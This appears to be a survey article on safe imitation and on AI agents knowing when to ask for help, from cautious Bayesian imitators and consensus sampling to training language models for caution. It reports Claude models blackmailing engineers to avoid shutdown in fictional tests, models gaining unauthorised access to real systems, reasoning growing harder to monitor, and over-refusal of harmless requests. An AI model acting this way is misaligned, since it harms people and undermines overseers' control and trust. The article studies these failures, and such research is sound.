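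The imitator asks questions only when its models disagree, even if the demonstrator's behaviour is random. If every kept model predicts that a driver slows on 90% of passes, the lowest probabilities any of them gives to slowing and not slowing are 0.9 and 0.1. These add up to 1, so the imitator never asks.

Each answer changes the weights. If the imitator asks twice and the demonstrator chooses A both times, the second model's share falls to 0.13, and the imitator drops it and relies on the first model alone. But if the second model was correct, the demonstrator would still choose A twice in a row a quarter of the time. The imitator would then have dropped the correct model, and it might never correct the mistake, because it updates the weights only when it asks. In practice, α therefore has to be much lower than 0.2.

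### What the guarantees cover

All the guarantees assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right. If that model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator always keeps it is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.6, this lower bound is 67% for α = 0.2 and 99% for α = 0.006.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, the lowest probability its models give an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. Bad actions can still become somewhat more likely. Suppose the first model is the true one and B is the bad action. The imitator takes B itself with probability 0.1. It asks the demonstrator with probability 0.4, and the demonstrator then chooses B with probability 0.1, which adds 0.04. The total is 0.14, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator had acted alone.

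An action's probability is multiplied by at most 1 plus the chance of asking. If that chance is 0.4 at each of ten steps, an unlikely sequence of events could become up to 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, times as likely. An action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero.

The growth slows because questions become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if we cube the chance of asking at each step, the expected sum of the cubes over an infinite run is finite. The imitator can therefore keep asking forever at a falling rate. For example, if the chance of asking at step t is 1/√t, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

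They also proved a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. The limit approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but very slowly. For extremely unlikely events, squaring that probability lowers the limit by a factor of only about eight. This theorem also requires the environment to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

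The constants in these theorems are enormous. The limit on the sum of cubes is

number of actions × (24/w + 12)/α³,

which is about 480 million for two actions, w = 0.6 and α = 0.006. An imitator that asked at every one of its first 480 million steps would be within it.

A small simulation gave much better results than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't follow their preferences. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent, including the true one by design, and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which would be recommendations, it asked the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

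A real demonstrator may not match any of the learner's models. Suppose a commuter stops the car on hearing a bicycle bell, but the models use only the camera image. They all miss the bell, yet they could still agree on how often the driver stops. An imitator that asks for help only when its models disagree would then never ask, even though all of them leave out the same confounder.

### Tying an optimiser to the cautious imitator

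An ordinary Bayesian imitator is a weak reference policy because it gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. In their work on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues proposed using the cautious imitator as the reference instead. The proof that this is at least as strict as using the real demonstrator takes one step. The KL divergence averages ln(π(a)/reference(a)), and lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise it. Suppose again that the first model is the true demonstrator:

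| New policy | Divergence from the imitator | Divergence from the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.69 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Always B | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Same as the demonstrator | 0.53 nats | 0 |

Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that where the models disagree, even perfect imitation uses up some of the budget, and no policy in this example can get below 0.51 nats.

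In the red-light example, one hypothesis predicts that the commuter stops and the other that the commuter drives on. If the imitator keeps both hypotheses, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero, so the penalty is infinite whatever the policy does. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser pick no action and ask for help. They suggest giving interrupted runs no reward, so that the optimiser acts whenever its budget allows.

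Nobody could build this method when it was proposed in 2024, because it needs every plausible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, with a weight for each, and a trained language model supplies only a single set of probabilities. Restricting the explanations to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many programs to check. The 2025 conference version still describes the proposal as a "theoretical alternative".

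### A version for existing language models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that can run on existing models. The method grew out of work on copyright protection. It combines k AI models, at least s of which should be safe, though nobody needs to know which.

1. Pick a model at random and let it generate a reply.
2. Calculate how probable that reply is under each of the k models.
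3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

For the first two models from the earlier example, with s = 1 and a single round, this gives the same result as the Bayesian imitator: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1, and no answer with 0.4. With three rounds, the chance of no answer falls to 6.4% and the chance of B rises to 15.6%. Kalai and colleagues proved that the risk of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", including harm that nobody could detect by inspecting the reply.

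One test of consensus sampling used images that could secretly encode a credit card number. Two of the three image sources were ordinary, and the third hid a number in every image. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time, but consensus sampling gave no unsafe images across 30 prompts. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts when limited to one round, but returned an image for every prompt when allowed four.

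This was an easy test, because the two ordinary sources were the same image model sampled twice and so agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap shrinks as replies get longer. If two models overlap by 90% at each token and the lowest-probability rule applies token by token, the chance of completing a 100-token reply without abstaining is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. If all the models are unsafe, the method offers no protection.

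The bound also does not prevent an adversary from increasing the risk up to the limit. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that consensus sampling becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models. Its own version tracks failed attempts so that it can identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task.

### Ensembles and estimates of risk

Robot engineers use signals of uncertainty that are easier to compute. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapts DAgger so that the robot decides when to ask for help. It trains an *ensemble* of several clones, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. If the clones choose very different movements, the state is probably unfamiliar.

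Disagreement among the clones doesn't flag states that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as moving a spoon close to someone's mouth. A second network therefore estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The robot hands control to the person if the clones disagree too much or the estimated chance of failure is too high. It takes control back only when its choice is close to the person's and the chance of failure has fallen below a lower threshold than the one for handing over. This prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

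The operator sets a budget instead of choosing the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the level that 1% of the states visited so far exceeded. This makes the workload easier to plan, but the thresholds are relative, so a robot that has mostly been in dangerous states will still act without help in most similar states.

In a study with ten users, each person supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58%. When the robots could also ask for help after training, they succeeded in every attempt at a simulated peg-insertion task and a real cable-routing task.

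Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Suppose five clones of the commuter reach the red light and give stopping probabilities of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The lowest probabilities are 2% for stopping and 95% for driving on, which leaves only a 3% chance that the car would ask, even under the cautious rule. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every important explanation of the data. A learned risk estimate has a similar weakness, because a network trained on records without collisions is unlikely to predict one.

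Language models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined groups of models that discuss medical questions until they reach a consensus. The final level of agreement barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on how the consensus had formed, including which answers had competed and for how long, reached 0.696. Counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of incorrect consensuses but only 3.3–5.5% of correct ones. A group's final vote may therefore be a poor reason not to ask, even when the record of its discussion contains useful warnings.

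### Choosing what to ask

What a robot should ask depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot's policy proposes several courses of action, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then selects the outcome that fits the instruction or answers "none of the above". Vision-language models are often overconfident in this role, so the method first calibrates them on tasks with known answers, using *conformal prediction*.

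For each calibration task, the researchers record the lowest probability that the judge gave to any correct option. If this was at least 0.2 in 90% of tasks, the robot later keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the judge gives 0.55 to putting a block in the left hole, 0.35 to the right hole and 0.10 to "none". The robot keeps the first two and asks "left or right?" If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If only "none" remains, the robot asks a person to take control and show it what to do, and later learns from the correction.

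The robot therefore makes its most demanding requests only when its skills are inadequate. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions were ambiguous. The statistical guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so a robot calibrated without roadworks has no guarantee when it encounters them.

Whether to ask also depends on who will answer. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy on records of how useful past interventions had been and how well the robot had managed alone. The robot asks when help is likely to improve the outcome. In simulations and a user study, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

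### Asking a mentor to avoid irreversible harm

A shrinking average error is not enough when a mistake can't be undone. A car with a 99.99% chance of completing each trip safely has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips safely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance. The learner never observes these chances. It can only ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

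Their first result is that, in the worst case, any learner that asks the mentor for help at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, equally common, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help a learner find it in the others. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the steps. If half its guesses are wrong and each wrong guess has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about one in 77,000.

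The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. The second assumption, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk limited in proportion to the distance between them. The algorithm then combines two methods:

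- A standard learning method keeps track of which candidate policies match the mentor's answers, and occasionally asks at random. This keeps mistakes rare.
- Before taking an action, the learner looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too different, the learner asks. This keeps each mistake small.

If the learner makes 100 mistakes and each adds at most a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most one in 10,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that as runs get longer, the total added risk and the *rate* of asking for help can both approach zero.

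*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Without help or prior knowledge, a learner cannot tell which is which. If it can ask a mentor for help, its average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same start. A learner that ended up in Hell would fall short of this standard even if it did as well as possible there.

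The number of questions is a serious obstacle. If ten numbers describe each situation, the 2024 paper's formula gives about 720,000 questions over a million steps, and the 2025 paper's gives about 530,000, both before constant factors. The 2025 paper suggests that starting with a set of recordings could reduce the number considerably.

Both algorithms also need a reliable measure of similarity, which the later paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, so both algorithms, like distance-based counts, can misclassify the roadworks as an ordinary pass.

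### When nobody can give a good answer in time

These guarantees also assume that the mentor answers before the learner has to act. If the imitator in the three-model example asks, gets no reply, and then chooses between A and B in proportion to their lowest probabilities, B's probability becomes 0.1/0.6, or 17%, which is higher than the demonstrator's 10%. At the red light, both lowest probabilities are zero, so they can't be scaled up to sum to one. The designers have to choose a separate fallback for when the mentor doesn't answer in time.

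When answers are slow, it is often best to ask earlier. At 50 km/h a car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so a question at the edge of the roadworks may come too late. Jiang and colleagues point out that delayed requests can lead to failures the robot cannot recover from. Slowing down as soon as the car sees the first warning sign gives it more time to get an answer and makes a late one less dangerous.

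Staffing has to allow for many requests at once. If 30 robots each need a minute of help per hour, one person can look after them all and be busy half the time. But if the same event leaves every robot stuck, the last one waits half an hour. Waymo's cars had this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an uncertain robot should not always stop, although stopping is a common fallback. Suppose driving on has a 1% chance of causing harm. Stopping is safer on an empty side street, where its risk might be 0.01%, but not on a railway crossing, where it might be 5%. A car should therefore make sure its exit is clear before it enters the crossing. More generally, engineers have to test fallbacks as carefully as any other action, and the learner should resolve its uncertainty while it can still wait safely.

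The demonstrator may also not know what to do. In a skid, a driver's answer may be no better than the learner's guess. Hoque and colleagues note that people's feedback can be unreliable in states they would not normally visit, because they can't easily tell what the right behaviour looks like. A conventional stability controller that has been tested on skids is a better fallback there than the driver. For decisions that can wait, the learner should be able to consult a specialist instead of the demonstrator.

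Sometimes no suitable person or controller is available to take over the decision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Whether a cautious learner can surpass people

A learner that does only what people might do, and otherwise asks for help, seems unlikely to become much better than people. If less restricted systems perform better, developers will be tempted to use them instead. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best possible performance.

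One reply is that matching the demonstrator is a minimum. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*, describe a pessimistic reinforcement learner that can defer to a mentor at each step. They proved that, in the limit, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the chance of deferring goes to zero. The theorem allows the learner to outperform the mentor but does not guarantee it. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, adds that if the learner is pessimistic enough, it will probably avoid causing any given new event that the mentor would never cause. This does not require the learner to copy the mentor's ordinary choices.

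Small improvements can also add up. Suppose that at each of 40 moves in a chess game, human players choose the best move 10% of the time. A program that always plays the best move never makes a move that would be strange for a person, but the chance of a person playing the whole sequence is one in 10⁴⁰. The program's divergence from human play is 40 × ln 10, or about 92 nats. A limit that allows this much divergence leaves room for far better play, but if the reward were flawed, it would also let the program choose people's worst mistakes every time.

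The learner cannot make moves that no person would make, unless it can suggest them when it asks the demonstrator what to do. Any suggestion the demonstrator accepts becomes part of the demonstrated behaviour. But people would then have to judge plans they could not have devised themselves, and a suggestion can make their judgement worse. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomised trial in which incorrect suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had been taught about AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

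## Teaching language models caution in unfamiliar situations

The methods for deciding when to ask a demonstrator rely on explicit quantities, such as weights on candidate models or distances between situations. A language model doesn't provide these in a usable form. Its developers can still train it to act conventionally, ask, or stop when a situation is new, and they can then check whether it does so in situations they did not train it on.

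Suppose a language-model *agent*, a model that edits files and runs programs by itself, has to speed up a payroll program. It finds a line that makes the program wait two seconds for no stated reason. Without that line, the program finishes sooner and still passes every test. The delay may be left over from an older computer, or it may prevent a double payment on the few nights a year when the bank's system responds slowly. This is the same problem as the commuter's junction, except that the agent has never seen this program before.

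### Why counts do not work for text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens, and the agent may have read 50,000 tokens by the time it reaches the delay. Almost every context is therefore new to it, so counting exact matches is as useless as it was for camera images.

Counting similar contexts together brings back the problem of deciding which contexts are similar. Two contexts of 50,000 tokens may differ only in whether a folder's name contains "test" or "live". Almost any general measure of similarity would count them as the same, but deleting the folder could be harmless in one and disastrous in the other.

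It is also unclear whose behaviour counts as the baseline. A language model first learns to predict text by millions of writers, and later training teaches it to act as an assistant. Copying "the demonstrator" in a new situation could mean copying any of those writers, depending partly on the situation.

Suppose 99% of the relevant training text shows ordinary assistants at work and 1% is fiction about rebellious machines. If a scene in which engineers plan to shut an AI down is 200 times as common in the fiction as in the rest, the odds that such a scene comes from the fiction are 200 to 99. A good predictor would therefore give a 67% probability that the text continues as a story about a rebellious machine.

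Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think something like this happened to Claude 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model acted as an agent in these tests, but nearly all of its training in good conduct had consisted of conversations without tools. They hypothesize that a model reverts to habits from the text it was first trained on when its training in good conduct covers a situation too thinly. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

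A KL penalty would not solve this problem, because it ties the new policy to a reference model that has the same habits.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they use some of them in training. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons because it expects a model to apply broad principles to new situations better than it would apply specific rules, though it concedes that rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

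In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but if its reasoning leads to an action that conflicts seriously with widely shared values, it should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. If it objects to a task, it should prefer raising concerns or declining to take part over drastic action of its own.

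The constitution also covers long tasks that Claude does alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making reversible choices. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. If it cannot see how to do a task within the rules, Anthropic would much rather it report this than bypass a safeguard.

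OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on the model's judgement about when to ask. The October 2025 version distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To avoid mistakes, it should limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. In its explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. An agent that cannot finish without unapproved side effects may seek approval or end the task with an error.

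Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it ranks human control above finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Microsoft had not used the 37-page draft in training when it published it in September 2026. It intends the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

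All three companies would want the agent to stop if removing the delay required a password it was not supposed to use. The decision is harder when no rule forbids the change. Microsoft's rule about failing a task does not apply then, because the agent has nothing to work around. OpenAI's approach depends on the agent noticing that the delay's purpose matters and that it doesn't know that purpose. Anthropic's default towards conventional behaviour applies, but programmers have more than one convention. Many would delete an unexplained delay, while a careful one would first look up who added it and why.

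### Training on cases and training on reasons

A written rule affects a model's behaviour only if training makes the model follow it, and Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of bringing behaviour closer to those ideals. They trained older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often each one misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the average rate of misbehaviour was 22%.

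The researchers first trained on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Even so, the rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty about the right course, keep to established rules, and argue openly against any rule the model found unjust while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The model still acted correctly in the resulting transcripts, but now it also discussed the reasons for its actions. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and training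 on a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

The last dataset moved away from the test altogether. In these conversations, the *user* faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The model has no tools and takes no action. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like cases:

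| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, correct actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

To make the advice data, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewrite (last row), training on advice helped less than training on plain cases. The benefit therefore came from the quality of the responses, and the advice format itself contributed little. The rewriting probably changed more than the reasons stated in the responses, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of those reasons.

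A separate, broader audit gives better evidence that the training generalised. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or larger set of test-like cases. Production models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

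They also tried to change the model's original habits directly, by training it on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. A large, well-made set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Another experiment added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were of no use for the requests, but models trained this way improved faster on the agent tests, which suggests that a list of available tools had been enough to make a situation unfamiliar.

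These results are only indirectly relevant to the payroll program. Blackmail is plainly wrong, and a model that recognises the dilemma can work out what to do, but an unexplained two-second delay does not look like a dilemma. The three tests also count only misdeeds, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### How far the training carries

Seven months later, another Anthropic team gave a less hopeful account. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his group now studies how training generalises because alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

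The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found datasets whose effects spread to particular tests, after trying many that worked less well, while Lindsey describes what often happens with newer and more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

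Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models reached the internet because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. In a fourth case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames weak operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a released model would do the same. But they show what can happen when an agent carries on with its task in an environment that differs from the one its testers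 intended.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. AI agents designed training to correct ten known faults, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, and researchers cannot write tests for situations that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic adds that the study did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

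### Recognising that information is missing

Before an agent can ask about the delay, it has to recognise that it lacks a fact it needs. Researchers test this with questions that can't be answered as posed, such as what Maria paid for apples, given their price but not how many she bought. The right response, which researchers call *abstaining*, is to point out that the number of apples is missing.

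The broadest test of 2025 was *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues. It combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Across the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of that training. A carefully written instruction helped but did not remove the problem.

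The scoring used in such training probably explains this. DAPO's rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so "the question doesn't say" scores −1. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, which is slightly better. Over many training questions, nearly all of which have answers, the model learns to always give one.

Penalizing wrong answers would make abstaining worthwhile when the model is likely to be wrong. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the model should answer only when p is above 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, recommends stating such a threshold in the question,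 so that the model can adjust its caution to match. The model still needs sensible estimates of p, which are hardest to get in unfamiliar situations.

Knowing that something is missing is also easier than knowing what to ask. *QuestBench* (Belinda Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removed one necessary fact from each problem and had models choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing. In planning, they tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option.

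These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the effect of the scoring rule does not depend on a model's ability and will persist wherever developers reward only finished answers.

### Saying "I'm not sure" and acting on it

A model may detect that a problem is missing information and still try to solve it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, gave reasoning models problems that lacked a necessary fact. Most of the models flagged early in their written reasoning that something might be missing, but then continued at great length, often to a definite answer. Models without reasoning training tended to identify the gap in far fewer words.

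The difference between expressing caution and acting on it matters more for an agent. An agent that writes "this delay may have a purpose" and then deletes the delay does as much damage as one that never considered its purpose. A warning helps only if someone reads it before the payroll runs. Developers therefore need to score what an agent does separately from what it writes.

Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks that lack a crucial detail and 100 that are complete:

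| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Voices doubt when a detail is missing | 90 | 60 |
| Stops to ask when a detail is missing | 15 | 60 |
| Stops to ask when nothing is missing | 2 | 10 |

A would score higher on a test of what the agents write, but it goes ahead without the missing detail 85 times, compared with 40 for B. B also asks unnecessary questions five times as often as A. Which agent is better depends on how common incomplete tasks are. If every wrong action takes two hours to repair and every question takes five minutes to answer, B's caution saves more time than its unnecessary questions take up as long as more than about one task in 130 lacks a crucial detail.

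What a model says is some evidence of how it will act. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, those that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. An agent could therefore describe a cautious policy correctly without following it.

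Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what an agent is about to do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. Until these methods are dependable, if an agent writes down no doubts, that is weak evidence that it had no reason to doubt.

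### The cost of too much caution

OpenAI published a simple measurement of this trade-off alongside *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The more cautious model gave two fewer correct answers per hundred questions and 49 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the benefit from a correct one. The models differ in other ways too, so caution may not explain the whole difference. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and on easy questions a model that declined half the time would lose many correct answers and avoid few errors.

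Caution does more harm when a model applies it to the wrong cases. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Llama 2 is an old model, but an agent trained to be cautious in new situations could also react to a task's wording instead of its consequences. It might ask permission to rename a file because the name contains "live", and then delete the payroll delay without asking because shortening a program looks like routine work.

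Anthropic acknowledges this drawback in the constitution, where it tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Asking often about trivial things also makes a model's important questions less useful, since people who have approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. In the payroll program, the agent can reduce these problems by first checking the program's history, then asking one specific question, "Does anything depend on this two-second delay?", and making every other improvement while it waits for the answer.

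## Setting and checking how far an improved policy may go

Developers need to know how a new driving policy or a faster payroll program will perform before they use it. They could find out by running it, but a bad policy would do damage during the test. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates a new policy's performance from records of the old one.

### Reweighting old records

The basic method is *importance weighting*, which estimates a new policy's results without trying it. It weights each recorded decision by the new policy's probability of that decision divided by the old policy's. The driver slows at the junction on 90% of passes. If a new policy slows on half, each slow pass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each full-speed pass gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 100 recorded passes, the 90 slow ones then count as 50 and the 10 full-speed ones also count as 50, which matches the new policy's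 mixture. Slowing adds two seconds, so the estimated average delay under the new policy is one second.

This method needs the old policy's probabilities but, unlike SPIBB, does not count visits to each state. It cannot correct for a hidden confounder.

In a task with many steps, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, while the new one picks the first action 75% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. A typical run of 20 steps contains ten of each action and gets a weight of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.056. About one run in a million contains only the first action, and it gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The estimate is still correct on average, but a few rare runs with large weights can dominate it. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 recorded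 runs are equivalent to about 12 runs of the new policy. If the task has 40 steps, they are equivalent to less than one.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. Two common refinements do not remove it. The first weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, and the second divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of the first can grow at least as fast as 2ᴴ for a task of H steps. The second can need on the order of 2ᴴ runs to reduce its error by a constant factor. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that the first refinement does not always reduce variance in tasks of fixed length, and gave conditions under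 which it does.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. But those frequencies depend on how the environment responds to each action, which is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate them from the same records.

### Testing one candidate on separate data

An estimate this noisy needs a margin for error. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that approves a new policy only if its estimated return, minus the margin, is at least a minimum the user chooses, such as the old policy's return. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable probability of approving a policy whose true return is below that minimum.

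1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate. This is the policy with the best predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use importance weighting on the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and keep the old policy.

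The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that was merely lucky. If 100 bad policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. The method keeps a bad policy's chance of passing at 5% by testing a single candidate on runs that weren't used to choose it.

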